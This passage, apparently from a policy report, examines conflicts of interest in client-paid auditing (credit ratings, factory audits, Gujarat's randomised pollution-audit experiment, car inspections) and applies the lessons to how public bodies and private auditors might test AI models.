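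Some economists think the higher ratings were more accurate. If issuers share more private information with agencies they pay, those agencies may learn good news that investors don't have. Later research found that more optimistic issuer-paid ratings predicted higher future profits. It also found that after the agencies began charging issuers, they became better at predicting defaults relative to agencies that investors paid. Higher ratings alone therefore don't prove bias. The increase was concentrated among high-fee bonds, which suggests bias, but a large issuer may also have more information to share.

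The Progressive Policy Institute's *Credit Rating Agencies Sending a Clear Signal* (2020) defends having bond issuers pay for their own ratings by arguing that the ratings have worked. Bonds with better ratings defaulted less often over ten years, even among the mortgage-backed securities at the centre of the 2008 financial crisis. But ratings can rank bonds correctly and still all be too high. Research summarised by the Review of Finance found that ratings were most optimistic for the types of bond that earned the agencies the most. In 2005, agencies earned 2.5 times as much from complex securities, such as those backed by mortgages, as from corporate bonds. By 2009, they earned more from corporate bonds, and corporate bond ratings had become the more optimistic.

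Long relationships seem to have a similar effect. *Is There a Relationship Benefit in Credit Ratings?* (Mählmann, 2011) found that companies that had dealt with an agency for longer received better ratings than similar companies but did not default less often. Investors partly allowed for this by paying less for those companies' bonds. This supports the defenders' claim that investors discount weak reports, but the inflated ratings continued.

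If reputation keeps agencies honest, they should be more honest when they have more future profit to protect. Becker and Milbourn (2011) tested this in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, using the growth of a third agency, Fitch. In the typical industry, Fitch issued fewer than one in ten corporate bond ratings in 1997 and about a third in 2007, but it grew much faster in some industries than in others. Where it grew more, Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings, and their ratings were less closely related to the interest rates investors demanded.

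The ratings also became worse at predicting default. In one estimate, where Fitch's market share was low, companies that S&P rated speculative were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it rated investment grade, the safer class. Where Fitch's share was high, they were 2.2 times as likely.

This is hard to explain by issuers shopping for the best rating, because Moody's and S&P rate nearly all American corporate bonds whether the issuer pays or not. Becker and Milbourn concluded that competition had reduced the future profits that made a good reputation worth protecting. They also checked whether Fitch had grown in industries where default was harder to predict. It apparently had not, because companies' accounts predicted default as well in the industries where Fitch had grown as they did elsewhere.

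Their conclusion still depends on the assumption that whatever made Fitch grow didn't also affect ratings in some other way. *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2015) re-examined the result for this reason, so the result is less secure than the finding that ratings rose when issuers began to pay. Competition doesn't always do harm, either. Becker and Milbourn cite research on insurance company ratings, which became more informative after S&P entered a market that a single agency had dominated.

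### Factory audits for foreign buyers

Clothing and electronics brands hire auditors to check whether their suppliers' factories obey rules on matters such as child labour, wages and fire safety. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries, conducted between 2004 and 2009 by one of the world's largest firms in this business. The brand usually paid for the audit, but sometimes the factory or an agent did.

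Auditors reported 8% fewer violations when the factory or its agent paid, about 5.9 per audit instead of 6.5. The researchers compared audits of the same factory, so permanent differences between good and bad factories can't explain the gap. Teams that included someone who had audited the factory before reported 4% fewer violations, after accounting for factories' tendency to improve from one audit to the next. The researchers recommended that audit firms regularly rotate the staff they send. This is cheaper than changing the audit firm.

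The brands nearly always decided which factories to audit and who would pay, so a factory that paid usually couldn't shop for a lenient auditor. This may explain why the difference was only 8%, and it makes the result better evidence about the effect of who pays than of who chooses the auditor. The result also covers only the violations auditors reported, since nobody went back to count the ones they missed.

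Auditors' skill had a separate effect. A team whose best-trained member had taken nine of the audit firm's courses found about one more violation per audit than a team whose best-trained member had taken two. This difference is larger than the one between factory-paid and brand-paid audits, which supports the defenders' point about expertise.

Audits can fail badly even when the factory doesn't pay. The New York Times found that private auditors repeatedly missed child labour at suppliers to well-known American brands. Compliance Week's *The auditor's role in supply chain due diligence* reports that some auditors left before the children arrived for night shifts, and others never went to the sites where children worked. An auditor quoted in Human Rights Watch's *Obsessed with Audit Tools, Missing the Goal* (2022) said that a thorough audit would include visits to workers' homes, but that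 the business doesn't allow time for them.

In 2012, auditors certified a factory in Pakistan under SA8000, a respected standard for working conditions. Weeks later, a fire there killed hundreds of workers, some trapped behind locked exits and barred windows. The European Center for Constitutional and Human Rights later called for auditors to be legally liable for deficient audits, as SupplyChainBrain's *Supply Chain Audits Lack Legal Weight, NGO Says* (2017) reported. Re:Structure Lab's *Social Auditing and Ethical Certification* (2022) discusses another proposal, a pool of auditors whom companies don't pay directly, but favours monitoring led by workers.

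### When reputation works

Reputation restrains an auditor when the people who rely on its reports can find out that a report was wrong, care about the error, and have some influence over who gets the next contract. Shareholders in a listed company come closest to meeting these conditions. False accounts often come to light when the company runs out of money, and shareholders who trusted the accounts lose their savings. Shareholders can also vote against keeping the auditor, and Cowle and Rowe cite evidence that they do so more often after a company corrects its accounts.

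Bond investors learn about errors more slowly, since an agency may rate a bond ten or twenty years before repayment is due. Some also don't want accurate ratings. Many pension funds and insurers are allowed to hold only bonds above a certain grade, so a fund that wants the higher interest on a risky bond benefits if the bond is rated too high. Fazeli (2020), in *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings*, found that Egan-Jones, an agency that investors pay, tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields. Charging the users of a report therefore doesn't guarantee that it will be honest. Stock analysts are a more hopeful case. Investors pay them indirectly and soon see whether their forecasts were right, and Becker and Milbourn cite research that found competition improved the analysts' work.

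A brand that buys from a distant factory can choose the auditor, but it may learn of a missed hazard only after a disaster. Until then, it may care more about having a certificate than about its accuracy.

The neighbours of a polluting factory meet none of the conditions. They may see or smell the waste water, but they can't measure what is in it, and in Gujarat they couldn't read the audit reports. The farmers in Kheda whose canal carried factory waste had good reason to care about pollution, but no particular reason to care whether an audit report was accurate, because they didn't use its figures to make decisions, as a shareholder does. They also had no say in hiring the auditor, because the factory didn't need their money or their approval.

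The people who breathe a driver's exhaust are in an even weaker position. They can't tell which cars passed a test they should have failed, or trace dirty air to the garages that passed those cars. One car does each of them so little harm that nobody has a reason to question its certificate. They also have no say in which garage the driver picks.

In these cases, only a regulator can make a bad reputation hurt an auditor's business. It can repeat some of the measurements, publish the results and take away licences, much as the Japanese regulator did when it suspended ChuoAoyama. Gujarat's pollution board could also strike off auditors, but it barely reviewed their reports, so they had little to fear.

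## The case for inspection by public bodies

If a regulator must watch private auditors closely to keep them honest, it might do better to send its own inspectors. The case for this is strongest where the people harmed are neither customers nor investors, as with factory wastewater and car exhaust.

A public inspector doesn't depend on a plant for business, because the plant can't take its business elsewhere. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, compared auditing in nine regulated industries to work out who should audit AI companies. They rate public bodies as more independent than private auditors for this reason, and also expect them to get better access. The law can force a firm to give the state access, and public bodies may be safer holders of information that bears on national security. Indian regulators can also close a polluting plant or cut off its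 water and electricity, which no private auditor can do.

Public inspectors are also answerable, at least in principle, to the people they protect. The farmers in Kheda could vote for the government that ran the pollution board. This control is weak because factory inspections decide few elections. Courts and public auditors can add to it, as the Gujarat High Court and the CAG did when they criticised the board.

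### Bribes, future jobs and political pressure

A public inspector has no clients to lose but can still take a bribe, just as a randomly assigned auditor can. An inspector who takes one risks losing their job, where an auditor would risk losing their licence.

In *Obtaining a Driver's License in India*, Bertrand, Djankov and colleagues (2007) offered some applicants in Delhi a bonus for getting a driving licence quickly. These applicants were more likely to get one, but also more likely to make illegal payments and to get a licence without knowing how to drive. The payments went through private agents, who could get their clients around the driving test. The government ran the test, and examiners did not need to compete for customers.

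Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) warned in *Inducing Indian Plants to Abate Pollution* that in Gujarat, too, the regulator's own staff may have had reasons to underreport pollution. They suggested checking the staff's measurements against a second, overlapping source.

Inspectors may also hope to work for the firms they inspect. This risk is greatest where few people have the necessary skills, as in AI. The UK's AI Security Institute has recruited staff from OpenAI and Google, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The institute would struggle to test those companies' models without such people, but some of them may want to go back. That possibility is a reason for rules on later employment, though it doesn't prove that anyone has treated a company leniently.

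Not every public body can compel access. The AI Security Institute credits its privileged view of how companies develop AI to "close collaborations" with them. A company can't dismiss the institute, but if access is voluntary, the company can stop cooperating, which gives it some of the power a client has over an auditor.

Public inspectors can face political pressure. A government that wants its AI companies to succeed may prefer not to hear, or not to publish, that a model is dangerous. In November 2026, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that staff at the American AI testing centre, a supposedly independent division of the Commerce Department, were answering informally to a White House office. The centre was tiny, had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). In August, the White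 House had also finalised a voluntary framework for testing the most capable models but had not released it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

A firmer legal footing would help. In June 2026 a committee of the House of Representatives advanced a bill to write the centre into law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). But a secure budget doesn't stop ministers or presidents from pressuring the people who run an agency.

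### What more inspections achieved in Gujarat

Regulators most often object that they have too few inspectors. If that were the main problem, paying for more visits should reduce pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested this with Gujarat's pollution board in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), separately from their experiment with private auditors.

The sample was 960 heavily polluting plants around Ahmedabad, Surat and Valsad. According to *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, a summary by J-PAL, a research network that runs field experiments, the researchers randomly assigned 481 plants to a treatment group and left 479 for comparison. Each treatment plant was guaranteed an inspection in the first quarter of the year and had a 66% chance of another in each later quarter. That averaged about three inspections a year, which brought the plants up to the official minimum.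 The board's own engineers and scientists made the visits, but they couldn't choose which plants got the extra inspections.

The programme more than doubled the number of inspections. In a 2014 working paper on the experiment, the researchers reported that the board was also more than twice as likely to cite a plant in the treatment group for breaking pollution standards. But it was no more likely to find an extreme polluter, defined as a plant at five or more times the limit, or to impose a costly penalty. Slightly more plants in the treatment group met the standards, but average emissions did not fall significantly. In their project report on Grantome, the researchers called the improvement expensive because the board had to inspect and threaten many extra plants to get a few to clean up.

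The researchers attributed the weak result to which plants received the extra visits. When the board chose where to inspect, it concentrated on the plants it expected to be dirtiest. The researchers estimated that it might visit one of these ten times a year, while half of all plants got less than one visit a year. The extra visits were assigned at random, so most went to plants that were less likely to be extreme polluters.

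The board used its serious penalties, closing plants or cutting off their utilities, almost only when plants were far over the limit. The manager of a plant moderately over the limit could expect more visits and letters, but had little more reason to fear closure. Annual inspections of the textile works in the 1995 court case likewise found violations but changed nothing.

Duflo and colleagues then used the data to model how the board chose plants and how plants responded. In their simulations, inspections assigned by the board reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. The experiment didn't measure this ratio directly, so it depends on the model being roughly right. Taking away officials' discretion over which plants to visit can protect against bribes to skip a plant, but in Gujarat the board's knowledge of where to look seems to have been worth more than that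 protection.

The board's information was nevertheless poor, and the researchers concluded that better monitoring would reduce emissions. Public inspection and private auditing may therefore work better together than either does alone. The board could use honest audit reports to decide which plants to visit and, unlike the auditors, it has the power to punish violations.

### Public stations and private garages

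Car testing should allow a direct comparison, because some American states use central stations and others license garages. A central station usually does no repairs, so it has no reason to pass a bad car to please a repair customer, or to fail a good car to sell a repair. A garage that does repairs may be tempted to do either.

In 1992 the EPA decided to give programmes in which garages both tested and repaired cars half as much credit for reducing pollution as test-only programmes. This discount, which was the agency's assumption, is the best-known figure for the difference between the two. States that relied on garages objected, and in 1995 Congress stopped the agency from applying the discount automatically. States could then make their own estimates and support them with evidence.

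The 50% figure is weak evidence for public inspection, even if it was about right. The discount compared test-only stations with repair garages, but it only partly compared public employees with private ones, because some states hired a contractor to run their central stations. A contractor that the state chooses and pays doesn't depend on drivers for business any more than a civil servant does.

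Pass rates don't show whether central stations work better either, because states differ in the age of their cars, their standards and their equipment. A low failure rate can mean clean cars or lenient testers. A good comparison would randomly assign similar cars to each kind of station and then measure their exhaust independently. No such experiment appears to exist, so the advantage of central stations is plausible but its size is unknown.

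### A three-step test from nine industries

A government may not need the same kind of inspector for everything. Stein and colleagues looked for a pattern in who audits what. They studied the airworthiness of civil aircraft, approval of medical software, radio devices, listed companies' accounts, the risk of financial securities, large online platforms, and cybersecurity at nuclear plants, power grids and defence contractors. The online platforms case is from the European Union, and the rest are American.

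Public bodies did more of the auditing where mistakes could do great harm to outsiders, where the risks were uncertain, and where checking was difficult or involved sensitive information. Nuclear cybersecurity and aircraft were the clearest cases. Private bodies did most of the work on radio devices, which are too many and too varied for officials to test each one. Stein and colleagues turned this pattern into three steps:

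1. Decide whether the audit is critical, based on the size and uncertainty of the risk, the cost of checking and the sensitivity of the information. A critical audit needs a public body, or a private auditor whom a public body appoints. The auditee may choose its own auditor only if the risks are well understood and the test is standardised.
2. Ask who has the staff, skills and access to do the work efficiently, or could acquire them. Private auditors suit a large volume of audits that don't require sensitive information.
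3. Choose the kind of auditor whose strengths match the answers.

For AI, Stein and colleagues want public bodies directly involved in tests for the gravest dangers, such as a model helping someone make weapons, especially when testers need access to the model's internal workings. There are few leading developers, so the number of such tests should be manageable. Private auditors under public supervision could check a company's management, most of its security, and its models' scores on standard question sets. This division can change over time. In several of the industries, public bodies audited first and learned enough to write detailed guidelines, and private auditors then took over some of the work.

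The test describes what governments do, and Stein and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure how well each system works. The pattern could reflect politics or habit as much as good design. The first step also relies heavily on standardised tests. Laboratory measurement of suspended solids is highly standardised, yet Gujarat's client-paid auditors often skipped the samples. A standard method makes a false reading easier to detect, but only if someone repeats the measurement.

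AI is also hard to place on their scale. A longer version of the study, *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (2024), scores each industry from 1 to 3 on the conditions that call for public auditing. Company accounts average 1.43, aviation 2.43 and nuclear cybersecurity 2.66. AI could score anywhere from 1.7, which is closer to accounting than to aviation, to 2.86, which is higher than nuclear cybersecurity. Some of the measures are crude. The uncertainty score, for example, depends partly on how many pages of international standards an industry has.

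### How many inspectors AI would need

Stein and colleagues estimated that a country with an AI industry as large as America's would need hundreds of public auditing staff. For other industries, they divided the number of officials who audit the industry by its revenue in billions of dollars. They then multiplied the result by 25, because they put the American generative AI industry at $25 billion in 2024.

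| Area audited | Public auditing staff | Staff per $1 billion of revenue | Staff for a $25 billion industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear cybersecurity | 36 | 66.67 | about 1,670 |
| Aviation | 1,822 | 28.92 | about 720 |
| Power-grid cybersecurity | 11 | 13.58 | about 340 |
| Medical devices | 1,207 | 6.54 | about 160 |
| Securities ratings | 30 | 0.19 | about 5 |

The nuclear figure is the least reliable. It is inflated because it divides the staff by spending on cybersecurity at nuclear plants, which is far smaller than the industry's revenue. The count for company accounts, omitted here, is misleadingly low because it includes two SEC officials but leaves out the PCAOB, the body that inspects auditors.

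The $25 billion figure is out of date because the industry has grown fast for two years. If the figure were four times as large, the aviation ratio would give almost 2,900 people and the medical ratio about 650. But a model doesn't become four times harder to test because its owner sells four times as much, and Stein and colleagues concede that revenue is a poor guide to the number of audits.

They also asked 11 specialists, three of whom worked for AI companies, how much work it takes to audit one model. For a critical model, the specialists estimated that each of four kinds of test would take 10 to 100 people a month: attempts by experts to draw out dangerous knowledge, tests of what the model tends to do, studies of how people use it, and studies of its wider effects. That adds up to 40 to 400 person-months per model. If six developers each released two such models a year, a public body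 would need 40 to 400 full-time testers. This estimate doesn't rely on revenue, and it supports "hundreds" as a rough answer.

The specialists made these estimates in the first half of 2024, with models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 in mind. Newer models can do far more, so there is more to test, although AI can also do some of the testing. The study's description of public AI auditing as limited is also out of date, at least for Britain, where the AI Security Institute now has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, and tests leading models before release. The institute has fewer people than the medical-device ratio implied even in 2024, though Britain can share some of the work with other governments.

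## What happened in Gujarat when plants stopped choosing and paying their auditors

A regulator with too few inspectors can also keep using private auditors but stop plants from hiring them. Gujarat's pollution board tried this in 2009 and 2010 with Duflo and colleagues. In the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities, about half of the plants that had to file audits were given a randomly chosen auditor paid from a central pool. The rest continued to choose and pay their own. Because plants were assigned to the two groups at random, later differences between the groups are good evidence of the new arrangement's effects.

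### Strict rules and cheap audits

The old system was demanding on paper. Every audit team needed four members, with degrees in environmental engineering, chemical engineering, chemistry and biology, and at least two of them needed a year's experience in environmental management. Teams had to renew their certification every two years. When the board struck off an auditor for an inaccurate report, it could also void the auditor's reports on other plants, so one false report could have affected all of the auditor's clients.

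The rules let the market set the price of an audit, and plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500) on average. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), the researchers' report to their funder, estimates that a thorough audit cost 20,000 to 40,000 rupees, depending on the plant. Textile plants, which made up most of the sample, were at the top of that range. The researchers' figure of 26,000 rupees for travel, sampling and analysis covers only the extra cost of taking real readings instead of inventing them.

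Many of the auditors the board considered most reputable told the researchers that they had cut back or closed their audit business. They said they couldn't produce accurate reports at a profit and had moved into environmental consulting. Consulting probably gave the auditors who stayed another reason to please the plants. According to *What Does Reputation Buy?* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), 44% of the plants in the old system hired a consultant in 2010 and paid about 34,000 rupees on average, more than they paid for an audit.

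### Assigning auditors by lot

The researchers started from a list of 2,771 small and medium-sized plants that the board classed as potentially high polluters, and picked 633 that seemed to fall under the audit rules. They randomly assigned half of these plants in each region to a treatment group. After the assignment, they collected the details that determined which plants had to file audits, and dropped the ineligible ones from both groups by the same criteria. That left 473 plants, 233 in the treatment group and 240 in the control group. The groups had similar fuel, waste water and past dealings with the board. However, among plants that filed audits, 24% of treatment plants had a bag filter, which catches dust, compared with 34% of control plants.

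The board sent each plant in the treatment group a letter explaining the new rules. The plant had to accept the auditor that the researchers had randomly assigned to it. The auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a fund that the researchers had raised. The fee was enough to cover a full audit of a textile plant and leave a small profit. Any certified private auditor could volunteer, and more did so than the researchers could use.

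An auditor who moved from the old terms to the new ones earned about 21,000 rupees more per plant. For an auditor who had been skipping the samples, doing the work properly added about 26,000 rupees in costs, more than the fee increase.

Technical staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings at treatment plants, measuring the same pollutants at the same places with the same methods. Half of these backchecks came within ten days of the audit. The colleges audited only the most polluting class of plants, which the experiment did not cover, so they were not competing with the auditors they checked. Auditors knew the odds of a backcheck, but the visits were unannounced. The board could not use the results to punish a plant, and in the first year the researchers set no penalty for an auditor whose figures were wrong.

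### What the backchecks found under the old system

Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also took readings at a sample of control plants. The auditors there did not know this might happen, and the results affected neither their pay nor the board's treatment of the plants. For the first time, the researchers could compare what auditors paid by the plants had reported with what was coming out of the chimneys and pipes.

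The clearest case is suspended particulate matter, the dust and soot in boiler smoke, which was limited to 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors reported that 7% of control plants were over the limit, while backchecks showed that 59% were. Of the auditors' readings, 73% fell between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, compared with only 19% of backcheck readings.

Accurate readings could also cluster just below the limit. Plants might clean their smoke only enough to pass, to save money, or officials might have set the limit at a level that most plants already met. But then the backchecks would have clustered there too. Pollution also varies from day to day, but chance should make the backcheck reading lower than the auditor's about as often as higher.

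A more serious possibility is that plants polluted less on the day of the audit, but this can't explain most of the gap between audits and backchecks at control plants. Plants knew the audit date in advance and could turn on their filters or run the boiler more gently, so an honest auditor might get a lower reading than an unannounced backchecker. But treatment plants also knew their audit dates and had more reason to clean up for the day, and their gap was much smaller.

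The backchecks also found more very clean boilers than the auditors had reported. Auditors gain nothing by making a clean plant look dirtier, so this is further evidence that they were skipping samples. Inventing a figure just under the limit costs them less than measuring and documenting a very low one.

Across all pollutants, the average audit reading was 0.30 standard deviations below the backcheck, which was enough to move many plants from failing to passing. A standard deviation measures how widely readings are spread, and using it let the researchers combine pollutants measured in different units.

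Some auditors were more lenient than others. The researchers could measure the accuracy of 17 audit firms that control plants had hired. Fifteen reported too little pollution on average, although for eight of those the difference was small enough to be due to chance. The worst firm's readings were 1.5 standard deviations too low on average. The other two firms showed no clear bias.

Duflo and colleagues suggested that accurate auditors survived by serving cleaner plants, which wanted the board to believe their reports. The head of the board said the board knew which auditors were good. Plants whose auditor ranked at the 75th percentile for accuracy received 22% fewer costly penalties than plants whose auditor ranked at the 25th. Accurate auditors also seemed to earn more, but with so few firms the difference in fees could be due to chance. Defenders of client-pays auditing are right that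 some clients will pay for an auditor with a good reputation, but in Gujarat this kept a few honest firms in business and did not make the rest of the market honest.

### Fewer false passes

The new arrangement greatly reduced false reports of compliance. The table compares the share of readings that auditors and backcheckers each reported as within the legal limit in the last audit season of 2010. The treatment figures are approximate because they are sums of the researchers' regression estimates.

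| Readings within the limit | Control: backchecks | Control: auditors | Gap (points) | Treatment: backchecks | Treatment: auditors | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pollutants | 55.7% | 84.5% | 28.8 | 61.5% | 66.9% | 5.4 |
| Water | 53.8% | 81.1% | 27.3 | 54.6% | 65.3% | 10.7 |
| Air | 58.6% | 89.7% | 31.1 | 73.1% | 69.7% | −3.4 |

At control plants, auditors reported about 29 more passes per 100 readings than the backcheckers found. At treatment plants they reported about five more, a gap 81% smaller. Roughly three-quarters of this difference came from auditors reporting fewer passes. The rest came from backcheckers finding more treatment readings within the limit, mainly for air pollution. That may mean the treatment plants had cleaned up, but it is weaker evidence because the researchers did not choose control plants for backchecks at random and favoured those whose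 auditors also worked in the treatment group.

The reform removed about 70% of the average under-reporting, but some false reporting remained. For water pollution, auditors at plants in the treatment group still reported about 11 too many passes per 100 readings. For particulates, 39% of their readings were just below the limit, compared with 14% of backchecks. That share was much lower than the control group's 73%, but some auditors were evidently still adjusting or inventing figures.

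The audit reports show the same pattern even without the backchecks. They contained more than 13,000 readings over both years. Auditors at control plants reported 83% of their readings as within the limit, and auditors at treatment plants were 15 percentage points less likely to do so.

### The same audit firms on both sides

The new terms may simply have attracted better auditors. The researchers could test this because the audit firms that volunteered were allowed to use their spare capacity at control plants, where the old terms still applied. In 2009, 9 of the 42 audit firms worked in both groups, and in 2010, 15 of 34 did. These firms worked at the same time for control plants that had chosen them and could drop them, and for treatment plants that could do neither.

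The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a pass at a treatment plant than at a control plant, slightly more than the 15-point difference in the full comparison across firms. A firm with several teams could have sent its most careful one to the treatment plants, which would also have been a response to the new terms.

The comparison is less conclusive when it uses the gap between audits and backchecks, because far fewer readings had a matching backcheck. The estimated improvement is then 0.15 standard deviations instead of 0.21, and a difference that large would occur by chance about 12% of the time. The estimate based on all the audit reports is more precise, but it can't separate changes in reporting from changes in pollution. If plants in the treatment group were getting cleaner, it understates how much more honest the auditors became.

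The result also makes several other explanations less likely. If auditors had reported more honestly because the higher fees left them better off, or merely because researchers were studying them, they should have done so at all their plants. Lack of skill could not have been the main problem either, since firms that reported inaccurately on one plant could report accurately on another. An auditor weighing the gains from leniency against its risks would behave this way, but one with an unconscious bias towards paying clients might too. The comparison therefore does not settle whether the leniency was deliberate.

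### Pay for accuracy in the second year

In 2010 the researchers replaced the flat fee at treatment plants with one that depended on accuracy. For each pollutant, they calculated

d = (audit reading − backcheck reading) / standard deviation of backcheck readings

They averaged d over six measures of water quality and separately over three air pollutants. The auditor's score was the average of the two results:

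score = (water average + air average) / 2

A score of zero meant that the auditor's readings matched the backchecks on average, and a negative score meant that they were too low. One of the pollution measures was biochemical oxygen demand, the amount of oxygen that microbes use as they break down waste in the water. The limit was 30 milligrams per litre, but among plants whose waste water received no further treatment, backchecks found an average of 191, with a standard deviation of 203. If an auditor reported 28 where the backcheck found 191, d would be (28 − 191) / 203, or about −0.8.

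The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000. The average stayed at 45,000, so paying for accuracy did not raise the overall cost of the audits. Even the lowest rate was well above the average price in the ordinary market. One weakness of the accuracy formula was that readings that were too high could cancel out readings that were too low, so it measured an auditor's overall bias rather than the accuracy of each reading.

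During 2009, the pollution that auditors reported at plants in the treatment group fell from season to season. Plants may have been getting cleaner, or auditors may have been starting to underreport again. When accuracy pay began at the start of 2010, reported pollution jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the control group, where it stayed roughly flat throughout. The jump was about as large when the researchers allowed for more complicated trends over time.

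This suggests that the bonus mattered, but every treatment auditor received it at the same time, so there was no randomly chosen group without it. Other things also changed in early 2010: the researchers drew auditors again, and they had shown each auditor how the formula worked by applying it to the auditor's own first-year readings. An auditor that has just learned that someone can score its errors may become more careful even without a bonus.

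There is tentative evidence that backchecks can make auditors more accurate even without a bonus. During the last audit season, firms reported more accurately at control plants after one of their clients had recently been backchecked, although their pay at control plants did not depend on accuracy. The researchers thought the firms had realised that control plants could now be backchecked too. If so, auditing at the control plants was becoming a little more honest, and comparing the reformed audits with it slightly understates the effect of the reform.

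### Less pollution, mostly from the dirtiest plants

An honest audit is meant to get the plant to pollute less. Between April and July 2011, about six months after the last audits, survey teams took samples at 408 of the 473 plants. To keep the effects of the two experiments apart, the researchers excluded plants from the emissions estimate if they had also received extra visits in the separate inspection experiment. According to *Supplement to "The Value of Regulatory Discretion"* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018), only 116 treatment plants and 120 control plants had no extra inspections, so the estimate is based on at most half of the sample.

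Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the treatment plants, though the estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.02 to 0.4. Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution, which the board prioritized and which had led the court to order audits. Air pollution was only slightly lower, and that difference could be due to chance.

Duflo and colleagues' report to the funder gives the change in more familiar units, with average biochemical oxygen demand of about 300 milligrams per litre at control plants and about 150 at treatment plants. Halving it matters to a river, but 150 is still five times the limit for plants whose waste water gets no further treatment. This helps explain why the share of readings within the legal limits rose by only 2.7 percentage points, from 57%, a change too small to distinguish from chance.

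The dirtiest plants accounted for almost all of the reduction. The two groups were similar across roughly the cleanest three-quarters of readings, but near the top of the range, pollution was more than half a standard deviation lower in the treatment group. None of the estimates for particular points in the range is statistically significant, but the pattern fits the board's practice of reserving serious penalties for plants far over the limit. The board threatened closure or cut off a plant's utilities in under 10% of cases when a reading was less than 1.5 times the limit, compared with over 70% when a reading was more than ten times the limit.

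The result also depends heavily on a few extreme readings at control plants. When the researchers capped the top 0.5% of readings, the estimated reduction fell from 0.21 to 0.14 standard deviations, and when they capped the top 1%, it fell to 0.11. Both estimates are still statistically significant, the second only barely. The researchers argue that the extreme readings were genuine, because those plants had a history of violations and their other samples were also far above average. That is a good reason to keep the readings, but it's still possible that, by chance, more of the very worst polluters were assigned to the control group.

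The evidence that pollution fell is weaker than the evidence that false reports fell. The fall in false reports is about six times its standard error (a measure of how far an estimate might be off by chance), while the fall in pollution is only about twice. The trial's entry in a public register, *Improving Third-Party Audits and Regulatory Compliance in India* (Duflo, 2016), dates from three years after the main paper, so the researchers had not publicly committed in advance to particular outcomes or to a way of handling extreme readings. This matters little for the fall in false reports because it is so large, but it matters more for the fall in pollution, which nearly halves when the top 1% of readings are capped.

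### Plants that filed no audit

About 30% of the plants did not file an audit in a typical year. In 2009, 70% of treatment plants and 74% of control plants filed one, and in 2010, 70% and 64% did. Neither year's difference is statistically significant. Some plants had closed, changed their products or disputed that the rules applied to them. Others apparently risked a penalty, and much of the failure to file went unpunished. The reform did nothing to stop plants from avoiding audits, and honest auditors are of limited use if the worst polluters can do so.

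Missing reports could also distort the comparison of auditors if different kinds of plants filed in the two groups. The researchers tried to correct for this by giving more weight to filing plants that resembled those that had not filed. The reduction in false passes was then 19 percentage points instead of 23, which is still large. The improvement in the average gap between audits and backchecks fell from 0.21 to about 0.17 standard deviations and was no longer statistically significant. This method can correct only for differences that appear in the board's records, such as a plant's industry, wastewater and past violations.

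Among plants that filed an audit, the reduction in emissions was smaller and not statistically significant, although honest audits should have had the most effect on audited plants. The researchers attribute this to especially dirty control plants avoiding filing, which would make the control plants that did file cleaner than the full control group and hide part of the effect. This is plausible, since the board's harshest penalties fell on those plants. But the same result would appear if a few very dirty control plants had produced much of the overall difference by chance, and the experiment can't fully separate the two explanations.

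### A regulator that could punish

Plants had a reason to respond to honest audits only if a bad one could hurt them, and in Gujarat it could. In the year before the experiment, the board had cut off water or electricity to about 10% of the plants that later filed audits and had ordered more than 40% to install equipment. The second figure is partly due to an unusual campaign on air-pollution equipment.

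Both groups of plants faced the same board, so the experiment did not test what honest audits would do under a weaker one. The clean-up was concentrated among plants at risk of closure, which suggests that the threat of closure was necessary. When Duflo and colleagues set out how the reform should work, they also assumed that more accurate reports would not change how much plants polluted unless the plants expected the board to read the audits and act on them.

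But the board had barely been reading the audits, and it isn't clear how much that changed. Treatment plants were about 6 percentage points more likely than control plants to receive a costly penalty, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If plants cleaned up because they feared the board, most did so before the board had to act. The researchers presume that plants expected the board to take the new reports more seriously, which is reasonable but hard to check.

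The board's letter announcing the new rules might also have alarmed plants by itself. The researchers doubted this because plants often received official letters, and this one did not make them more likely to file an audit. Duflo and colleagues later tested a different letter, which reminded plants of the emission limits, and found no significant effect on pollution. But that letter went out shortly before the final survey, so plants had little time to respond.

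### Costs, and what two years could not show

Proper audits cost about $400 a year more per plant than the old ones, and backchecks added about $180. Over the whole experiment, Duflo and colleagues estimated costs of about $1,300 per plant and benefits of about $7,300. They called these figures tentative, with good reason. They valued cleaner air and water using the charges that China and Colombia impose on polluters. More than 60% of the benefit came from lower particulate emissions, although the overall fall in air pollution was not statistically significant. Plants' costs of reducing pollution were also hard to measure. In the report to the funder, the researchers conceded that they could not rule out that the reform had left society no better off.

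The trial also tested the new arrangement under unusually favourable conditions. The researchers raised the money and drew the lots themselves, so the trial doesn't show whether the board would have kept the pool funded and the draw fair without them. The plants were small or medium-sized by investment, and none belonged to the most polluting class. Nobody measured the accuracy of the colleges' audits of that class. The researchers guessed that those audits were more accurate, partly because most of the colleges were non-profit and had less reason to please clients.

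J-PAL's *Improving Third-Party Audits and Regulatory Compliance in India*, a summary for policymakers, suggests that similar reforms, adapted to local conditions, would probably work in other audit markets. The main paper, however, says the findings may not apply to other industries or countries. Even in Gujarat, two years may have been too short for plants and auditors to find ways around the new rules. The researchers thought the results might weaken if, for example, the backcheckers began to collude with the auditors.

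## Whether competition makes car inspectors more lenient

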